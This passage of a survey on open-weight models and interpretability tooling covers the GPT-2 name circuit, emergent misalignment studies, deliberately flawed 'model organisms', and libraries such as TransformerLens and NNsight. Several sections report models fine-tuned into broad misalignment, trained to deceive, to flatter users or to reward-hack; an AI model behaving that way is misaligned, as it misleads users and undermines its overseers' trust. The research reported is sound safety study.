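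A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a score for every token that could come next. With published weights, a researcher can read and change the activations, the intermediate numbers used to calculate those scores, which users of a closed model normally can't do. She might replace one component's output with the output it gives for a different sentence and see whether the model's answer changes. She may see that an activation rises whenever the model gives a certain answer, but she has to change the activation to find out whether it contributes to that answer.

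With open weights, researchers can also retrain a model. Some companies sell fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for their closed models, but customers can use only the versions the company makes available. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether stopping fine-tuning early could prevent a harmful side effect. With open models, they saved a copy every five steps and tested the copies. They could not get such copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they could only rerun the training with smaller adjustments and test the result.

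Finally, open weights let researchers repeat an experiment exactly. If a company alters or withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on the old version.

Researchers still need hardware, but often not much of it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs that each used a single graphics processor, although it was an expensive data-centre model.

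### The succession of standard models

The table lists the main families. The last column shows the number of versions available in October 2026 on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of open models.

| Family | Developer and first release | Training text published? | Versions on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | No | 1 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | Yes | 1 |
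| Llama | Meta, 2023 | No | 3 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, 2023 | No | 12 |
| Gemma | Google, 2024 | No | 18 |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI, 2024 | Yes | 2 |

GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights, is small enough to run on a laptop, and OpenAI's licence lets almost anyone use it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for studying how models change during training. It trained models of several sizes on the same public text in the same order and saved 154 copies of each along the way, so researchers can find when an ability appeared.

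Neither GPT-2 nor Pythia was trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request, so they are poor subjects for questions about chatbots. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen families include versions that were. Llama became popular early among people who adapt open models, so plenty of software was written for it. Gemma comes in small sizes, and Google has published feature dictionaries for it. Qwen comes in many sizes, mostly with permissive licences. OLMo's developer publishes the training text and copies of the models saved during training, as EleutherAI did for Pythia, but the OLMo models are much more capable.

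These properties plausibly explain why researchers adopted each family, though a survey of researchers would be better evidence. Gemma and Qwen make up 30 of the 40 models on Neuronpedia, partly because of which developers and volunteers contributed to the site. The other ten include DeepSeek's V4 Flash and two OpenAI models, one from the open gpt-oss family.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

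The classic study of an open model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. For example, the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

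GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads that mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence and replaced part of one head's output with what it produced for the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the score difference fell, the head had been carrying information about the names. They started at the output and worked backwards, and arrived at a circuit (a set of connected components that performs a task) with three main steps:

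1. At the second "John", some heads register that this name has already occurred.
2. Other heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, which steers the final group away from "John".
3. The final group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because heads in another class unexpectedly took over the copying. An experimenter who removed one head at a time could have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

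Wang and colleagues then tested their own explanation. They switched off everything outside the circuit, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the score difference. But suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is sufficient. A researcher who finds one copy will get a good score on this test and still have missed half of the explanation. They therefore also required the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after losing the same heads. In symbols, if F is the average score difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in it, then

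|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. For random choices of K it was. But a search for bad cases found sets of heads for which the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original 3.56. The circuit explains most of the behaviour under normal conditions, but it is not a complete account.

Other researchers soon used the circuit. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, one of the original team, and several new colleagues automated part of the search. Their program tries removing each connection in turn and leaves out those that barely affect the output. They tested whether it could recover circuits that people had already found by hand, including this one. Jack Merullo and colleagues at Brown University found that a larger GPT-2 model reuses most of the same kind of circuit to name the colour of an object. The two tasks share about 78% of their heads.

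Later work also corrected the study. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. A group at Google DeepMind found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that scores like the 87% depend heavily on how the experimenter switches off the rest of the model. Since everyone had the same weights, differences in the network could not explain such differences in scores.

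Researchers now doubt that heads are the right units for such explanations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that networks do not naturally divide into parts such as neurons and heads, because one part can respond to several unrelated things.

The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because there were so many earlier findings to compare with. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. The gap is probably due to scoring, since they checked only which of the two names the model scored higher. Results from the same model and task are comparable only if accuracy is measured the same way.

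The circuit's fame has made it less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit in detail but credits it to Anthropic, although most of the researchers who found it worked at Redwood Research. A system that reports this circuit may be repeating its training data instead of discovering the circuit through its own analysis.

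### Emergent misalignment

A second line of research began with a closed model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, first released in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. "Misalignment" here means that a model behaves in ways its developers and users do not want.

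A later account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports that after GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 coding examples, 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The eight questions exaggerate the effect somewhat. Schreiber and Goldstein note that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a class, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code.

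Betley and colleagues used open Qwen models for two further experiments. In one, they tested copies of a model saved every ten training steps. In the other, they fine-tuned a version that had never been trained for conversation. That version also became misaligned, so the developer's conversation training cannot be the sole cause.

In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published smaller and stronger examples of misaligned models. Betley and colleagues report that Turner's group wrote three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and used them to fine-tune Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and one very small change to a model was enough to cause misalignment.

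The small change is an adapter. Fine-tuning normally adjusts whole tables of weights. An adapter leaves a table W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

new W = W + BA

In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, a typical table might have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. In the smallest kind of adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row, so there are only 10,240 numbers to train and share. Anyone with the original model can add the adapter to get the same misaligned model.

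Open weights lowered the barrier to entry enough that Nadaf, a researcher without an institution, could run the experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). He used the three published adapters. He also had the original Qwen model read the same answers twice, first after a description of the speaker as reckless, then after one of the speaker as careful, and recorded the difference in activations. When he removed this difference from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the difference to the original model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

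That is good evidence that the effect depends on something already present in this model. The intervention is not yet a remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The small model also failed to reproduce an important feature of the original discovery, which was that misalignment is lower when the insecure code is presented as teaching material. In the small model, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material.

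Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice share nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reused the published datasets and found that the similarity depends on the training data. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions from medical and financial advice in an OLMo model scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. In all three shared datasets, people ask for advice, which made the direction look more general than it is. The yeast deletion collection had a comparable weakness, since all its strains shared the peculiarities of one genetic background.

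Li and colleagues also offer a less mysterious explanation of the effect. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each question lay from the average for the training examples. Questions closer to the training examples got worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This fits with a different kind of explanation in Soligo (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A model can learn to give bad advice on just one subject, but only with an extra penalty in training, because general misalignment fits the examples better and is more stable.

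It is less clear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. Far smaller models have shown misalignment rates of up to 40%, but they were trained on bad advice rather than insecure code. Li and colleagues found that rewriting content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, lowered the rate by 52.5% on average, so the format may explain part of the difference.

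Researchers have a similar dispute about early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before misalignment appeared and still keep an average of 93% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had judged from their Qwen runs that early stopping was unlikely to work. The two teams used different models and tests, but the models and data are public, so a third group could run both tests on both sets of models.

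Some findings have turned out to be artefacts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers, and the quick recovery disappeared once the lengths matched.

Sharing models and datasets has not been enough to make results comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that reported rates of misalignment also depend on the questions, the AI model that grades the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. A model that has only become worse at answering can also look misaligned. Phage researchers shared the plaque assay, a reliable way to count viruses, as well as the viruses themselves, but misalignment researchers had no equally reliable way to count misaligned answers.

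Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts. They tested all 200 resulting models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using up to 3,202 questions. Models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour misbehaved in quite different ways. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

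Interest in this line of research began with GPT-4o, so the open models probably did not start it. The first paper already included open models, and the team published its data. About four months later, Turner and colleagues made the effect stronger and reduced the compute needed to study it. Morgan's fly stocks likewise began to circulate after the first mutants had attracted attention. Measuring how much the open versions added would require counting research groups with and without access to the adapters.

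### Models with a deliberate flaw

Turner and colleagues called their misaligned models "model organisms", and Nadaf uses "organism" for any model narrowly fine-tuned into misalignment. Wang and colleagues had used the comparison in a sense closer to the biological one, hoping that studying one task in GPT-2 small in detail would reveal things that hold in other models, as studying flies can reveal things about other animals.

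In the newer sense, a model organism is a model to which researchers have given a known flaw. It is more like an Oncomouse than a species. The original model corresponds to the inbred strain, the adapter to the added gene, and a model trained on good answers to the healthy control. A mouse strain is useful for cancer research because every animal has the disease the researcher wants to study. A flawed model likewise gives researchers many examples of behaviour that might be rare or hard to recognise in ordinary models.

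Researchers can test an interpretability method on a model they have trained to deceive, because they already know what the method should find. If a method finds no sign of deception in a commercial chatbot, either the chatbot is not deceptive or the method doesn't work. If it also finds none in the model trained to deceive, researchers know the method has failed. Sharkey and colleagues list this kind of test, which checks hypotheses about a model's internals, among the ways to validate interpretability research.

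*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) illustrates how researchers make such models. It covers four flaws, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Training on about 20 examples, repeated ten times, was enough to make models with 7 to 20 billion weights sycophantic, while reward hacking took about 1,000 examples. The team trained each of these models five times from different random starting points, but had the resources for only one run for models with 70 billion weights.

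The ease of deliberately training a flaw into a model is a reason for caution. A flaw that comes from 20 repeated examples may be represented in the network quite differently from one that develops over months of ordinary training, and it may be much easier to find. Biologists have the same worry about a mouse whose tumour comes from a single engineered gene, but they can compare the mouse with human patients. Interpretability researchers have few confirmed natural cases of deceptive models for comparison.

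### Objections to relying on open models

Open models are less capable than the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index of model capability. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months. On the index, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, scores 158.2.

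*How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI found that open models lag by six to seven months in computer security. The AI newsletter Interconnects objects that such comparisons run every model in the same simple set-up, rather than with the software that developers train their models to use.

For most interpretability research, a lag of a few months hardly matters, because researchers study models that are much older than the newest open ones. Nadaf's Qwen model, for example, was almost two years old. Open models have also long since overtaken GPT-4o, the model in which emergent misalignment first appeared. On Epoch's index, a late-2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, and an open Qwen model from July 2025 scores 145.8. The lag matters more for behaviour that appears only in the most capable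 systems. Outsiders can't examine the internals of a system that capable until an open model catches up, and by then companies may have deployed such systems widely.

Undisclosed training data are a more lasting problem. Nadaf found that the structure behind misalignment was present before his fine-tuning began, but he could not tell where it came from. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by training a model further on known examples and studying what changes. To study a model's original training, they need a model like Pythia or OLMo, where they can search the training text and compare versions saved during training.

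Developers also replace their models quickly. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Plus in February 2026 and Qwen 3.6 Plus at the end of March. An old model remains available as long as somebody keeps the file, but an adapter or feature dictionary made for one model generally does not work on its successor. Researchers therefore have to choose between a well-studied model and one that resembles the systems people now use. Phage researchers could study T4 for decades because more advanced natural phages did not keep replacing it.

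The most serious objection to open weights is misuse. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its security index, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A stock centre can refuse an order, but a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Fine-tuning, which interpretability researchers need, also lets others remove a model's safety training.

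Much of the research described in this section could still have been done under a ban on releasing the most dangerous models, because it used small or old ones. But such a ban would widen the gap between the models that outsiders can examine and the most capable ones. Publishing stronger models would narrow this gap but make the misuse problem worse. A developer could instead let approved researchers examine a strong model's internals on the developer's computers, though the developer would then decide who takes part and could withdraw the model at any time.

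## Open-source interpretability libraries

Published weights are a large file of numbers, so a researcher also needs software to run the model and look inside it. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, an open-source library for this, in 2022. He writes on its project page that after leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on interpretability, he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He found excellent software for using and training models, but "very little to dig into their internals". He modelled the library's interface on that of Garcon, Anthropic's private interpretability tool.

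An older copy of the TransformerLens documentation, *Transformer Lens*, gives the library's main design aim as making the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible. Donoho credits the same kind of quick iteration with much of the recent progress in AI.

### Activation patching

A library like TransformerLens loads a model and gives a standard name to each point, or hook, where a researcher might want to read or change activations. One command runs the model and saves the activations at every hook. Another runs the model while the researcher's code changes some of the activations.

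Activation patching uses both commands. The researcher copies activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Wang and colleagues used a form of it to find the name circuit in GPT-2 small. A simpler example uses the sentences "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each word, and the researcher copies one list at a time from the France run into the Italy run:

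```
saved = activations from running the model on the France sentence

for each layer:
    for each word position:
        run the model on the Italy sentence,
            but use saved[layer, position] in place of its own numbers
        record score("Paris") - score("Rome")
```

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the sentence has five words, so this takes 60 short runs. Here are some results with invented numbers:

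| What the researcher copies into the Italy run | Score for "Paris" minus score for "Rome" | Share of the change to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.0 | 0% |
| Layer 2, at the country's name | +3.6 | 95% |
| Layer 2, at "is" | −4.0 | 0% |
| Layer 9, at the country's name | −3.2 | 10% |
| Layer 9, at "is" | +3.2 | 90% |

The unaltered France sentence scores +4.0, so a complete change would be 8 points. Copying layer 2 at the country's name moves the score by 7.6 points, or 95% of that. In this example, the information about the country starts at the country's name, and by layer 9 most of it has moved to "is", where the model chooses the next word.

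Patching can only detect what differs between the two sentences. The model must also use the word "capital", but both sentences contain it, so copying the part of the calculation that depends on that word changes nothing. To find that part, a researcher would need another pair of sentences, such as one that asks for the capital and one that asks for the currency.

### Rewriting a model or wrapping the original

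Anyone can change a model's internal activations without a special library, by attaching code to the model's own program. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that sets three units in a Llama model so that it outputs "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes six lines of ordinary code and three with the NNsight library, which is a small saving for one experiment. Differences in internal names between families of models are a larger nuisance. For example, Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so code for one fails on the other.

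Early versions of TransformerLens solved this by rewriting models in one general program. The developers worked out how to fit each new model family's weights into it. According to Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, every new architecture (a model's basic design) took a lot of work, any difference from the model's original program could cause bugs, and the library fell behind the models people wanted to study. Version 3, released in April 2026, instead runs the original program, which usually comes from the company Hugging Face. A short adapter for each architecture matches the parts of that program to the library's standard names.

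The rewrite of TransformerLens also changed some of the numbers researchers saw. By default, the old version adjusted a model's weights so that its scores for the next word averaged zero. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 for three words, for example, became 3, 0 and −3. The probabilities stayed the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores, but two laboratories using the defaults of different versions would report 6 and 3 for the same word in the same model. The migration guide calls the end of this default the biggest change in the library's behavior.

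Other differences were accidental. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that errors in the scores of the rewritten Mixtral, an open model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This is negligible compared with the score difference of 3.56 in the name-circuit study. But Mixtral sends each token to only some of its sub-networks, and a tiny error can occasionally change which ones it uses. The errors could therefore matter more in a study of how Mixtral selects sub-networks.

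NNsight has always worked on a model's original code, and it accepts any network written in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. It keeps each model's own names for its parts, so Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer on top that makes the names consistent across models. TransformerLens had standard names first and moved to the original code later, so users of both libraries can now work in much the same way, on the original model with standard names.

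The newest library, interp-engine, comes from the makers of Neuronpedia. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing: interp-engine* that they built it to run their own website and then released it. It adds hooks to vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models quickly. Lin claims more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's software on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open model. In the demonstration on the same page, one task finishes about seven times faster. The two figures probably measure different things, since throughput counts all the tasks a computer is working on at once.

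| Library | What it runs | Coverage its makers claim | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | Its own rewritten model | About two dozen model families | Slow to add new models |
| TransformerLens 3 | The original, through an adapter | 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release | No settled way yet to spread a model over several processors |
| NNsight | The original | Any PyTorch network | Names differ between models |
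| interp-engine | The original design, on fast serving software | 34 standard hooks, over 50 models checked | Too new for independent tests |

These numbers are hard to compare. Most of the 9,000 models must be variants of the same 48 designs, and the TransformerLens developers keep a separate list of those they have checked from end to end. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed patching in NNsight, the older version of TransformerLens and two other libraries, and found little difference in speed on the larger models. TransformerLens did take about three times as long to load them. They conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library mainly for its features and ease of use.

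### Running experiments on a shared computer

Many researchers lack the hardware to run the largest open models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so just holding them in memory requires at least eleven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, keeps such models loaded for researchers to use. A user writes an experiment in NNsight and sets it to run remotely. NNsight turns the code into a description of the experiment and sends it to NDIF, which carries out the experiment during the model's calculation and returns only the results the user requested. Several people can share one copy of the model because each person's changes last only for their own run. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, remote patching was faster than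 local patching for models with at least 3 billion weights.

One institution runs NDIF's expensive equipment, as with the Sloan sky survey, but NDIF's users can also intervene in the models' computations. The operator decides which models to load and can't offer closed models unless their owners agree.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to show the need for NDIF. Among those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored 40% or less on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The team suspects engineering difficulties are part of the reason. Researchers may also prefer small models because they are cheap to run and others have already studied them. If hardware is the main obstacle, the share of papers on very large models should have grown since NDIF opened. A new sample of papers could test this.

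### Graphs of features

With patching, a researcher has to decide which activations to copy, and a positive result does not explain what they represent. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which starts from features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that appears to stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The result is a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the model's answer. Anthropic released an open-source version, circuit-tracer, in May 2025. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how it works:

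1. The library takes certain parts of each layer and stands in for them with transcoders, small networks trained to imitate those parts while using only a few features at a time.
2. It holds the model's other complicated steps fixed at the values they had for this sentence. Each feature's value is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. A "Texas" feature with the value 5 might get 4 from "Dallas", 0.7 from "state" and 0.3 from whatever the transcoders failed to imitate.
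3. It removes weak connections, and the researcher labels and groups the remaining features by hand.
4. The researcher changes some features in the model to test whether the graph is right.

Hanna and colleagues applied this to a small Gemma 2 model, using a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. The graph for this sentence contained features for Texas, and the graph for a similar sentence about Oakland contained features for California. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their value in the Oakland sentence. The probability of "Austin" fell to 9%, and that of "Sacramento" rose to 30%.

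This is good evidence that those features can control which state's capital the model names, but weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because features may never reach ten times their usual strength in ordinary text.

The library runs on TransformerLens by default, with NNsight as an experimental alternative. Hanna and colleagues say it can handle models with up to 14 billion weights, while earlier open-source software for such graphs stopped at 2 billion. People who don't write code can make the graphs on Neuronpedia.

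### Whether other groups could repeat the method

Anthropic's original findings came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, so other groups had to try the method on open ones. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a study by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues that Neuronpedia published in August 2025, reports the results. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

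Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote circuit-tracer, and EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own version. Lindsey and colleagues report that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, though the small models often did less interesting things. Gemma 2's graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin.

Some results disagreed with earlier research. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Hanna and others had already explained this behaviour using a different method. Goodfire's graph had much narrower features, including one that responded only to years ending close to 11 and one that favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from the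 way transcoders are trained.

The same problem is clearer in research on addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by something like trigonometry. Circuit tracing instead finds what look like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers. Writing separate software protects against programming mistakes, but if the transcoder method itself breaks up the spiral, every group that uses it will still find the lookup table.

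The groups also divided work that would have been slow for any one of them. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports that four teams built and compared eleven kinds of transcoder. Some of the most useful results were negative. For example, extra training made a set of transcoders imitate GPT-2 better, but the share of influence that the graphs could trace to the input rather than to unexplained errors fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Other laboratories can now skip that experiment or try to improve on it.

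Lin also says that Anthropic spent significant time helping the other organisations understand and implement the method, and Anthropic researchers co-wrote the study. The study therefore shows that other groups could repeat the method with its inventors' help, but not how well they would have done with only the published papers and code.

Later extensions are better evidence on that point. Neuronpedia reported in April 2026 that the OpenMOSS group had extended circuit tracing to attention heads, which the original graphs largely left unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to image-generation models, although each graph explains one feature at one step, not a whole image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, includes circuit-tracer among the main ways of finding circuits.

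### How many people use the libraries

Evidence of how widely TransformerLens is used is patchy. In 2025 a commenter on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, counted over 500 public software projects that depended on it, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens* puts its star count at 2,593, but stars are little more than bookmarks. The library's own page lists eight pieces of research that used it. Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them, and the list seems to stop in 2023, so it is weak evidence of how far the library has spread since.

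No one seems to have measured what share of interpretability papers use each library. Citation counts would be a poor substitute, because a paper may cite a library only to compare it with another, and many people use software without citing it.

The total number of graphs made with circuit-tracer on Neuronpedia can be a misleading measure of its use, because users made most of them in the first two weeks. About two weeks after the release, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported almost 5,000 graphs, or about 330 a day. Eight weeks later, Lindsey and colleagues reported a total of over 7,000, which means users had made only about 40 a day since Lin's report. Many of the early users probably tried it only once, and others may have started running the library on their own computers, where nobody counts the graphs.

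Training programmes are a more convincing sign that the libraries brought people into the field. ARENA, a widely used interpretability course, teaches with TransformerLens and includes an exercise in repeating the name-circuit study. Callum McDougall, who wrote the course, called the library invaluable to it. The summer course in yeast genetics similarly gave newcomers methods they could take home. But a popular course also increases the number of projects that use its library, whether or not the students would have chosen it.

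None of these numbers shows what would have happened without the libraries. TransformerLens appeared around when public interest in language models surged and good open models became available, so its users might have entered the field anyway and written their own code.

Version 3 of TransformerLens roughly doubled the number of supported model architectures in a single release, which may provide a natural experiment. If library support leads to more research on a model, papers on the newly supported models should increase relative to papers on models the library already supported. However, NNsight users could already study most of the new models, so the effect might be small even if having at least one library that supports a model matters a great deal.

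### Who maintains them, and what happens when they are wrong

For several years, TransformerLens depended mainly on one person, Bryce Meyer. In 2025 he appealed on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a junior colleague. He said that $30,000 would cover the rest of the year. The Bloomington fly centre spends more than that in an average four days. Nanda, who was no longer involved in developing TransformerLens, paid for two months.

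Meyer later had to step back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had been contributing for only a few months, took over in February 2026. Larson shipped version 3 two months later. The handover worked partly because Meyer knew a suitable person from an earlier job, which is a fragile way to maintain software that hundreds of projects rely on. The old version is also still in use, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that one of the main sets of tests for that version is switched off, so changes to it go in largely untested.

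When many groups use the same software, they also share its mistakes. In 2025 an update to Hugging Face's software made the layers of Llama and Qwen models return their activations alone, instead of a tuple with the activations as its first item. Code that took the first item would still run, but it could now get the activations for only the first sentence in a batch. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day, although he describes them as basic checks and not a guarantee.

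Lin says that while checking interp-engine against other libraries, its makers found several incorrect outputs in those libraries and helped correct them. The announcement doesn't name the libraries or describe the errors, so readers can't tell from it which published results might be affected. Users of the yeast deletion collection, by contrast, could look up many of the known faults strain by strain.

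Comparing libraries is a good way to find mistakes, but it misses errors in code they share. TransformerLens 3, NNsight and nnterp all run Hugging Face's version of a model, so if that version differs from the one the developer trained, all three will give the same wrong results.

### Whether coding agents make shared libraries less necessary

By 2026, AI agents could write much of this code. A researcher can ask one to attach hooks to an unfamiliar model and may no longer need a library to get started. This removes part of the original reason for TransformerLens, because Nanda had complained about how much each newcomer had to build alone.

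The developers of the libraries seem to expect agents to use their work rather than replace it. Lin suggests that researchers tell their agents to use interp-engine. Agents also make the libraries easier to build. Lin's team built interp-engine with AI assistance, and Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures. If that tool works, it would reduce the labour that held TransformerLens back for years.

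In the threshold model, agents reduce the effort needed to enter a field whether or not anyone shares code, but they do less to make results comparable. Suppose 50 laboratories each have an agent write their patching code. Some of the programs will contain errors like the one with the first sentence in a batch, and each laboratory will have to find its own. The programs may also differ in ways nobody notices, such as whether they adjust the scores to average zero. But one mistake would no longer affect all 50 laboratories at once, and disagreement between their results could help expose it.

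Making code easier to write could also lead to too many libraries. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is an attempt to bring thirteen methods of finding circuits into one workflow, because each already had its own software and data format. Agents can translate between formats, but somebody still has to check the translation.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how much a library still helps. Researchers could give agents the same patching tasks, on models where the correct results are known, and let only half the agents use a standard library. If both groups made equally few mistakes, the case for maintaining shared libraries would be much weaker than it was in 2022.

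## Released feature dictionaries and tools for browsing them

With open weights and a library such as TransformerLens, a researcher can read every activation in a model. Most activations mean little on their own, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set called a feature dictionary. Training dictionaries for a whole model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have released theirs, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone browse them.

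### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, a fixed pattern across the units. Suppose part of a model has two units but represents three concepts: dogs along (1, 0), French along (0, 1) and recipes along (0.6, 0.8). A text that contains the recipe concept at strength 5 then has the activation 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

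The autoencoder has to work back from the two numbers to the concepts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a table of weights and adds constants to get a score for each feature. The function σ sets a score to zero if it is below that feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second line, the decoder, adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths f to produce x̂, a rebuilt version of the activation.

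In the toy example, let the constants be zero, the encoder weights (1, −1) for dogs, (−2, 1) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes, and the thresholds 2, 2 and 4:

| Activation | Scores for dogs, French, recipes | Strengths after the thresholds | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, −6, 1.8 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 4) | −4, 4, 3.2 | 0, 4, 0 | (0, 4) |
| (3, 4) | −1, −2, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |

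The last row is partly a guess, because a French text about dogs could also have the activation (3, 4), and this autoencoder would label it as a recipe.

Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make the following loss as small as possible over billions of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the number of features with a strength above zero, multiplied by a penalty, λ. If the activation is (3, 4.2), the recipe feature alone can rebuild it with a squared error of 0.0144, while the dogs and French features together rebuild it exactly. With λ at 0.1, the losses are about 0.11 for the recipe feature and 0.20 for the pair, so training favours the recipe feature. With λ at 0.01, the losses are about 0.024 and 0.020, so training favours the pair. The features in a dictionary therefore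 depend partly on the λ its makers choose.

### Why training is costly

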